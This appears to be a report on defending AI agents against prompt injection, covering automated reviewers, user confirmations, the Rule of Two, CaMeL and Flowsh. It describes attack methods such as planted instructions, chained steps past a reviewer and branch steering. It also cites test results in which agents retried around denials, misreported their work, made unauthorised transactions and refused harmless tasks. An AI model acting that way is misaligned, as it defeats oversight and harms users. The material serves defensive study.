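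### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an isolated area where by default it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot use the network. To do something outside these limits, it requests approval. With Auto-review, a second model, instead of the user, considers the request. The sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

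*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review and sent the other 720 to Auto-review, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

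In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of actions in which the agent overstepped on its own. It also caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2 percent when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the missed actions too minor to need blocking. Red teamers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

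OpenAI adapted Auto-review for its always-on dots and tested it on six categories of threat: data disclosure, destructive actions, financial commitments, misuse of access, unauthorised communication and ambiguous authorisation. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed. It made 30 edited records per category this way. For example, Astra might remove the part of a message in which the user had given permission, and the reviewer then had to notice that the permission was missing.

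OpenAI's reviewer did somewhat worse on ambiguous authorisation than on the other categories. OpenAI had made many of its cases borderline on purpose and did not expect perfect recall. Anthropic's classifier had the same problem when it mistook a vague request for consent. Both systems were worse at judging what the user had allowed than at recognising dangerous actions.

A reviewer that denied every request would have perfect recall, so OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees and measured how many the reviewer denied. It then compared versions of the reviewer's instructions by both recall and denial rate. Stricter instructions can catch more harmful actions, but they tend to interrupt more legitimate work. Some of the employees' requests may have been ones that should have been denied, so the denial rate is not exactly a false-alarm rate.

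An agent might also try to get around a denial, and each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. In a test that began just after a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so the test was not part of that training.

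Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers against prompt injection in July 2026, in a study that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. No attack succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode.

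This comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. Without any safeguards, the latest Claude models failed only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no failures to prevent. The result for Codex is more informative, because Auto-review cut the attack success rate by about 70 percent. The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon afterward.

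### Whether two layers multiply protection

The Opus 5 card describes auto mode's scanner and reviewer as layers that "fail independently". If that were true, their miss rates would multiply. If a scanner missed 16 percent of attacks, as BrowseSafe does, and a reviewer missed 5.7 percent, as Anthropic's classifier does on synthetic data leaks, together they would miss 0.9 percent.

But the second number has to be the reviewer's miss rate on the attacks that the scanner has already missed:

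P(both miss) = P(scanner misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the scanner missed).

If the attacks that get past the scanner are also harder for the reviewer to catch, the reviewer will miss a larger share of them than of attacks in general. If it missed half of them, the combined miss rate would be 8 percent, about nine times the figure from multiplying the two separate miss rates.

Auto mode's design makes Anthropic's scanner and reviewer less likely to fail together in some cases. The scanner might miss planted text because it is in French, but a command to forward invoices looks the same to the reviewer whatever language prompted it. The reviewer never sees the page, so wording that fools the scanner cannot fool the reviewer in the same way.

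Other attacks can get past both the scanner and the reviewer. The landlord's email in the earlier example asked for bank statements. A scanner could classify the email as ordinary correspondence, and a reviewer could treat sending the statements as part of the tenant's request. Both checks are harder when an attack stays close to what the user asked for. The reviewer also gives no protection against an attack that uses only actions it never sees, such as edits inside the project folder.

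The scanner may also miss the same attacks that succeed against the agent. In Anthropic's coding tests, which used only the probes, the probes reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from about 45 to 14 in 8,000 attempts, but on Mythos 5 only from about 36 to 33. The few attacks that worked on Mythos 5 may also have been hard for the probes to detect, or the warnings may not have changed what Mythos 5 did. On computer-use tasks, the probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, but attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded in about half of the 14 scenarios.

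Anthropic could measure how often the scanner and the reviewer miss the same attacks by testing each alone and both together on the same set of attacks. Its published browser results cover only the model without safeguards and the model with both, so they show that the combination worked well but not whether the two layers failed independently. Even a direct measurement would apply only to the attacks tested, because an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that get past both.

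*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack of this kind by a researcher named Rehberger. The reviewer judged actions one at a time, and the attack got hostile code to run through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. One version worked in three of five attempts and another in four of five. The samples are very small, but the attack was not among the 72 scenarios in which auto mode had a perfect score. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as informative and described auto mode as a convenience feature.

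## Asking the user before consequential actions

Developers can also have the agent ask the user to confirm a risky action before taking it. OpenAI built confirmations into Operator for actions such as making payments, sending emails and deleting calendar events. It judged some actions, such as buying or selling stocks, too risky even with confirmation, and barred the agent from helping with them.

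ChatGPT agent combined confirmations of individual actions with watch mode, which let the user supervise the agent and step in at any point. Once the agent's visual browser entered a sensitive site, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI lists both safeguards as protection against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, but lists only watch mode as protection against misuse. Watch mode can establish only that someone is there, since a user can keep the conversation open without paying attention to it.

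### How often agents ask

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalising any action that affects the outside world. In July 2025 it reported that the agent asked in 91.0 percent of the cases where it should have (its confirmation recall). The two versions of Operator scored 90.8 and 92.1 percent. OpenAI said the new agent's figure was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

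The agent did better on critical actions. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as those on a cloud document, and 99.9 percent of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI also manually tested eight tasks in which the agent could easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it never shared any without confirmation.

These tests measured how the agent handles ordinary work. An attacker who controls the model's behaviour may also be able to stop it from asking, because the model learned to ask. In coding agents, the software around the model often enforces approval instead. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. It is harder to persuade the agent to skip approvals enforced this way, but this rule produces far more requests,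 most of them about harmless actions.

### The workplace test

OpenAI later measured how much confirmations change an agent's behavior. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it tested its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks were designed to be easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but they could all be completed safely. The models did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the version with the policy by default.

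The table shows how often two of the models caused unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
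| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half. The rate fell by about 80 percent for transactions and by a little over a third for data exfiltration and outside communication. Astra's overall rate barely changed, and its data exfiltration rate rose from 4.3 to 4.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

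One likely reason is that a payment is easy to recognise. The agent reaches a button that spends money, and the policy requires it to stop there. A leak can happen during routine work, such as when an agent shares a dashboard with a group that turns out to include outsiders. The agent can ask only if it notices that it is about to disclose something, and an agent that notices may well avoid the leak without a policy. If so, confirmations help most when a model would recognise a risky step but take it anyway. Astra seems to do that less often than Sol, so a larger share of its remaining failures would be steps it did not recognise as risky.

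Training may have made the policy partly redundant. Astra did better overall without the policy than Sol did with it. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such policies, so Astra may have asked the user before some of these actions even without the policy.

This also affects comparisons between models. In its launch material, OpenAI reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than Sol on an internal test of computer use, and that additional confirmation and automated review improved both models further. In the card's figures, Astra's rate is 82 percent lower than Sol's without the policy but 62.5 percent lower with it, and the latter is closer to what users would experience.

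An agent that reliably asks for confirmation in clear cases can still make unauthorised payments in confusing ones, because it won't ask if it wrongly treats a purchase as already authorised. The older ChatGPT agent achieved 100 percent confirmation recall on payments, while Sol had a 7.4 percent rate of unauthorised transactions in a workplace test designed to be much harder.

### What an approval has to get right

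The figures so far cover only the agent's behavior, but confirmations also depend on the user. A confirmation can stop a harmful action only if the agent asks for it, the request describes the action truthfully, and the user reads the request and is able to judge it.

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber, and a forged email in the inbox gives new bank details. The agent asks whether to pay £480 to the plumber. The user reads the question and says yes, and the money goes to a criminal.

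The premise that the agent asks the user before acting has the best support, at least for payments and other critical actions. The workplace test shows that this premise is weaker when the agent fails to recognise what it is about to do.

Asking for approval is a useful safeguard only if the user reads the request. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. An early figure from Anthropic was that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the security newsletter Resilient Cyber took as a sign that human review was not working as designed. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. But the approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

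A better test includes commands that people should reject. Anthropic ran such a test when it compared manual review with auto mode, its automated alternative. According to the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

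The decline is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still let through more than four in five dangerous commands. Either they were not reading carefully from the start or they read the commands without recognising the danger. They may also have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was making auto mode the default. Even after a large adjustment for both, the testers would still have done far worse than the classifier.

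Low detection by users limits what a better-behaved agent can achieve. The share of harmful actions that confirmations stop is

P(stopped) = P(agent asks) × P(user refuses, given that the agent asks).

If an agent asks before 91 percent of harmful actions and users refuse 13.6 percent of those requests, confirmations would stop about 12 percent of harmful actions. Asking before every harmful action would raise this only to 13.6 percent. The two numbers come from different products, and people may find a payment request easier to assess than a shell command, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agent. But once an agent asks reliably, nearly all further improvement has to come from users refusing more of the harmful requests.

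Frequent requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. Trębacz and colleagues found that some Codex users turned to full access mode, which removes the limits the software enforces. Others wrote exceptions that were far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", and a Python program can do almost anything the computer permits. In describing how it runs Codex, OpenAI says that low-risk actions should run without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review, but these broad exceptions let both run without review.

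Asking the user relies on the request being truthful, and the published evidence on this is mostly indirect. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could write a request that looks benign. They were discussing an automated reviewer, but a person reading the same request would have the same problem.

OpenAI has also tested whether its models misreport their work. In one test, it gave models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final answer admitted that the tool was missing. In the updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6 percent, both at maximum reasoning effort. In a coding test that OpenAI had built to provoke misleading reports, Sol produced them four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that discourage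 such behaviour in its products. The tests cover reports on finished work, not requests for approval, but a model that misreports its work could presumably also misdescribe an action when asking the user to approve it.

A request for approval can also be false even when the model is honest. In the plumber example, the agent treats the forged email as genuine and repeats its claim to the user. Training the model to be candid would not help, because the agent is already accurately reporting the conclusion it drew from the email.

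Developers can have ordinary software display the exact recipient, amount or command, so that the user does not depend on the agent's summary. This makes the request accurate, but often harder to understand. For example, a user who means to pay a plumber might be shown a criminal's account number and not notice, because few people know their plumber's account number.

Asking for approval assumes that the user can judge the action. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise and fatigue as reasons people approve commands without understanding the consequences. Someone who uses an agent to write software because they can't write it themselves is poorly equipped to review its commands. Other requests require context the user doesn't have, such as whether a spreadsheet contains a hidden page of salaries.

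People may judge better when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections will have nothing to do with safety, because users can also reject a plan for being a poor way to build something, but they do show that people read plans and disagree with them. Plan approval can come too early to catch an injection, because the agent may not open a page with planted instructions until after the user has approved the plan.

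Overall, the evidence supports asking users a few specific questions about things they can check, such as an unexpected price or an unfamiliar recipient. There is much less reason to rely on a user's approval of a command when they have already been asked to approve dozens of others.

### Agents that the user has told not to ask

Confirmations are especially awkward for an agent that works while its user is asleep or busy, because the work may stop for hours. Coding agents ran into this problem first. Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Dots also use Auto-review and let users set their own preferences in Custom Rules (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*).

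The hardest case is a user who tells a dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. The user may be approving every action in advance, or may only want to avoid interruptions. Either way, the user probably doesn't want the dot to send confidential files to a stranger. The dot can skip such an action and report it later without interrupting the user, though this means that a legitimate task sometimes goes unfinished.

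Before launch, OpenAI's internal and external red teamers gave dots a range of instructions, some very broad, for email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. They then tried to hijack the dots or extract data, often by posing as coworkers or as services such as a marketplace website. The early rounds exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask. It reported that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios.

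Codex and dots have different policies, and the software that runs dots also gives its policy a higher priority among the model's instructions. That probably matters for the never-ask case, because if the policy ranks above the user's messages, the model should follow it under the instruction hierarchy even when the user says otherwise.

The policy also removes some decisions by restricting contact with agents outside the dot's own ecosystem unless the user explicitly requests it. In the message-board test, Astra had engaged with the board in 27 percent of runs. When running as a dot, it never engaged, so it did not need to judge the messages or ask the user about them.

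OpenAI also ran dots through a harder version of the workplace test that kept only the cases most likely to go wrong. Severe misalignment occurred in 0.84 percent of cases, slightly less often than when Astra ran in Codex with Codex's policy. This figure counts only severe outcomes, so it is not comparable with the 3.0 percent in the earlier test. The comparison with Codex also does not isolate the effect of the new policy, because the surrounding software and the policy's priority changed at the same time.

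OpenAI released dots with some weaknesses remaining. It judged the release appropriate because attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either highly permissive prompts or advanced techniques across several surfaces. Needing advanced techniques is a real obstacle for an attacker, but needing a permissive prompt is a weaker one because users write the prompts, and people tired of approving requests have an obvious reason to make them permissive.

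## Limiting the damage a deceived agent can do

Training, monitors and confirmations each miss some attacks. Containment restricts what the agent can reach, change or send, which limits the damage when an attack does deceive it.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible under such restrictions. In one of its examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Telling the agent not to do such things is a weak defence, because a deceived agent may ignore the instruction. A repository rule that rejects unapproved packages works whatever the agent tries to do. If the agent can propose changes but not merge them, the bad code also never reaches production, though the attack may still waste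 the developer's time.

Limits on individual tools can be too loose for a particular task. In another example from the guide, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task it was given and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

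### Removing one of three abilities

Suppose a user who is moving house asks an assistant to compare removal companies' emailed quotes with the prices on their websites and book the cheapest by email. The assistant needs to read private mail, read outside web pages and send messages. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker who can use all three can steal data. In this example, one company's website contains planted instructions to send the user's bank emails to an outside address. The assistant's developer can stop the theft by removing any one of the three abilities.

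| Ability removed | What the planted text can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private mail | Leak only what the user typed into the request | The assistant can't see the quotes, so the user has to copy them in |
| Reading untrusted content | Nothing, because the assistant never reads it | The assistant can't check the websites |
| Sending data out | Distort the comparison | The user has to send the booking email |

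For this task, having the assistant draft the email and the user send it is the restriction that reduces the assistant's usefulness least. The same restriction would reduce the usefulness of an agent meant to work overnight much more.

Two of these abilities are harder to remove than they look. An assistant with no web access can still receive untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. It would also have to ignore mail from strangers, who might include the removal companies. If the email tool is removed instead, the assistant can still send out private information by putting it in a web address that it opens.

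### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision rather than autonomously, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

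In Meta's examples, the rule leads to different designs for different jobs. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it asks the user before booking anything and does not open web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant that fills in forms on unfamiliar sites runs in a browser with none of the user's accounts logged in. A coding agent that can change a company's production systems reads only material filtered by author.

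An agent can also switch between configurations during a session. For example, it can research a topic on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal files. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent regained that ability, instructions it had picked up on the web could lead it to send the files out.

Meta does not present the Rule of Two as complete protection. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or less serious effects of an injection, such as a misleading answer, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading the request. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences. Fogel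 said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present.

The rule is also hard to apply to the newest products. OpenAI's dots browse the web, connect to users' accounts and act while the user is away, so they can have all three properties at once. In that case, they comply only if Auto-review, which still misses some attacks, counts as reliable validation. Meta acknowledged that background agents would be difficult to fit into the rule and said it would keep researching how to use other agents for oversight.

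*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a broader version of the idea, that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and it recommends building agents for narrower jobs. David C passes on a simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to send mail from the user's account, because the stranger has no right to do so.

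### Limits in OpenAI's products

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it disabled ChatGPT's memory and limited the agent's terminal to GET requests, which fetch data from a server. The terminal could use these requests only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government statistics, along with associated information. These measures made the agent less useful because it could not, for example, use the terminal to fetch an arbitrary file or recall preferences the user had mentioned a month before.

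OpenAI also blocked some websites associated with illicit activity, which it listed as a measure against misuse. Blocking them does little against prompt injection, since an attacker can plant instructions on an ordinary shopping site or in an email.

OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the terminal restrictions, the memory ban and watch mode. Its later agents have most clearly gained freedom from supervision. Dots can work without the supervision that watch mode required, and Auto-review can grant Codex network access without involving the user. The agent in Atlas worked inside the user's browser, and OpenAI advised people to use it in logged-out mode when a task did not require their accounts, leaving users to apply a limit that could have been built into the product.

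OpenAI also seems to have become more flexible about web addresses. The original deep research agent could not construct addresses or visit arbitrary ones. By 2026, OpenAI was applying a check called Safe Url to searches and navigation in deep research, and to navigation in Atlas.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on whether a link's exact address was already public. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses found by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can open an address in the index automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's data. If the address is not in the index, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. Allowing only well-known sites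 would not be enough, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which could train users to click through them.

In the house-moving example, the assistant could open a removal company's public price list without interruption. If planted text led it to add the user's bank balance to an address, the resulting address would almost certainly not be in the index. OpenAI presents the check as protection only against data leaking through the address itself. The check does not determine whether the price list is accurate or contains further instructions.

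According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most attacks the company sees on ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. Most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is for the remaining cases. Telling the agent to find another route is safer than showing a warning, which the user may not read.

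### CaMeL

The Rule of Two removes an ability from the whole session. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how information moves between them. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

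CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the mail or web pages. For the house-moving task, it would write a short program to find the quotes, open the companies' websites, extract the prices, compare them and email the cheapest company. The quarantined model reads the mail and web pages but has no tools. It can only return values, such as a price, for the program to use. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

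The planted instructions to forward the bank emails reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The privileged model never receives them, and the program has no step for forwarding bank emails. The attack therefore cannot add an action to the program, however persuasive its wording.

Planted text can still corrupt the values that the program uses. If the program takes a company's email address from its website, text planted there might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The program would then send the attacker the booking, perhaps with the user's home address and moving date. CaMeL's tracking is meant to prevent this. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and before each tool call it runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the call. A policy could block private details from going to an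 address that came from a web page.

### What CaMeL costs

A planner that cannot see the data has to plan for anything the data might contain, so some tasks fail. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

Later tests found larger drops in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used 112 tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop was generally smaller for stronger models, probably because they are better at writing a program for data they have not seen.

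Those tests used no policies, so they measured only the loss in performance from separating the planner from the data. Policies can reduce performance much further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Such a large loss may be avoidable, because their own agent, which always tracks and checks data, completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It also resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs that included one.

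Operating a computer through its screen is harder still. An agent normally looks at the screen after every click, but a CaMeL planner must write the whole plan, including what to do if a cookie banner appears or a button has moved, before seeing anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that does this. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. It kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models working normally.

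CaMeL's design also rules out some requests. If a tenant gives an agent a landlord's email and says "do what this email asks", the steps are in the email, which the planner is not allowed to read. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of separating the planner from the data. An ordinary agent could misjudge which of the landlord's requests to follow, a risk CaMeL avoids because it cannot take its steps from the email.

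### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding steps to a plan, but the attacker can still influence which of the existing steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a fake button might lead the quarantined model to misreport what is on the screen, so that the program follows a branch written for a different situation and clicks on a malicious advertisement. Policies are little help because the same click can close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is under the cursor. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model to check the first, but they expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

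The protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that all used CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the lead agent to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database agent and the lead agent both followed their original plans. But the lead agent put the summary, including the planted text, into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

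In the larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used it separately. When the researchers required agents to pass outside data through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded. This requirement lowered task completion by only another 3.2 percentage points on average in the delegation test.

Garby and colleagues point out that data tracking also has gaps, because it protects information only in the parts of a system it covers. For instance, if software outside those parts reruns a blocked program, the fact that it was blocked can reveal something about the secret data, and repeated runs can reveal more. They designed their alternative to have fewer such gaps and verified its security guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

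Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. Because CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, these policies cannot naturally express requirements about the whole task, such as that a security agent must resolve or escalate an incident before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the complete plan before it runs, which also lets the planner repair an unacceptable plan before any tool is used.

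### Using data tracking to ask fewer questions

Coding agents usually rely on a sandbox, which is either strict enough to block useful work or loose enough to let some attacks through. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that downloads research papers and compares them with a confidential design document. A strict sandbox blocks the download or access to the document. A loose one allows both, so instructions planted in a paper can get the agent to install a malicious package that sends the document to the attacker.

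Flowsh is a command shell that tracks what each command reads. Every file has a label listing its permitted readers, and the output of a command can go only to people allowed to read everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, a summary of both can go to

{Ana, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}.

A second label records whether any of the input was untrusted. Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, and blocks unsafe network requests before they leave the machine. It asks the user to approve an action only when the labels do not establish that the action is safe, and the request describes the effect, such as a possible leak of a confidential file.

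Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task, but the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Flowsh made 22.5 times fewer requests, and the completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of the attacks in 19 test cases succeeded when no user was available to approve actions, even when the researchers let the attacker control everything the model produced after the injection.

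Nineteen cases would be weak evidence about a model's judgement, but they are more persuasive here because Flowsh does not rely on the model resisting the attack. It does rely on correct labels, so a confidential file marked as public would get no protection. The reduction in requests may matter as much as the blocked attacks, since people who see fewer requests are more likely to read them.

### Can prompt injection be solved inside the model?

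All of these limits have drawbacks, so their value depends partly on whether models will eventually resist prompt injection on their own. David C argues that models may never resist it completely, because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to treat the two differently makes it less likely to obey planted text, but it can still happen, and attackers can search for the cases where it does.

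Even a very low failure rate can matter if attackers can try many times. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At the same rate, an attacker who sent one message to a million inboxes read by agents would expect about 1,000 successes.

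OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, adding that the nature of prompt injection made deterministic guarantees difficult. Fogel made the same argument about the missing boundary in June 2026, as Poireault reported. Fogel works for a security company, which has an interest in the problem remaining unsolved, but OpenAI has an interest in it being solved.

The best reply is that attacks on the newest models rarely work. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. No attacks succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode either, though that result also reflects safeguards outside the model. People also receive honest requests and scams in the same inbox, and employers still trust them with money. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social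 engineering better than a person would.

These results show progress, but they are weaker than they look. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.4 percent. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same test, so some of its resistance may have come from not doing the tasks. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model tested, only 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.1 percent for the much more capable GPT-4.1. But Flash Lite completed only 27.8 percent of harmless tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as proof of immunity, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

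The two positions are largely compatible. People who think the problem cannot be fully solved can accept that attacks have become much rarer, because their argument rules out a guarantee, not a low failure rate. Their argument also applies only to the model, since CaMeL separates instructions from data in the software around it. People impressed by the low rates can accept that a rate measured on known attacks is not a guarantee, and that a low rate matters less when a single successful attack would do great damage. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for an agent that summarises newsletters, but not for one that can empty a company's bank account.

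Containment can also fail. In some attacks Fogel described, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. A limit protects the user only if the agent cannot change it and an attacker cannot use the actions it permits to cause harm.

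## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

Attacks on the same model can all fail in one test and mostly succeed in another. The attack success rate depends on the surface, the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapts, and which safeguards are on.

Attack success rates can vary widely for the same model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attacks succeeded in a coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of scenarios. With safeguards, that share was 57.1 percent. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so the safeguards seem to have stopped every attempt in only three more scenarios.

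Few developers published this much detail at the time. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's disclosures for Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3. Only Anthropic gave attack success rates for each surface, showed how they rose with repeated attempts, and reported results with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google gave only relative improvements. A buyer who saw a single score for each model could not have known whether that score was closer to Opus 4.6's result in coding or in the graphical interface.

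### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is again

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 percent, but Anthropic reported 2.0 percent. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15 percent per attempt, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2 percent, would give 2.2 percent.

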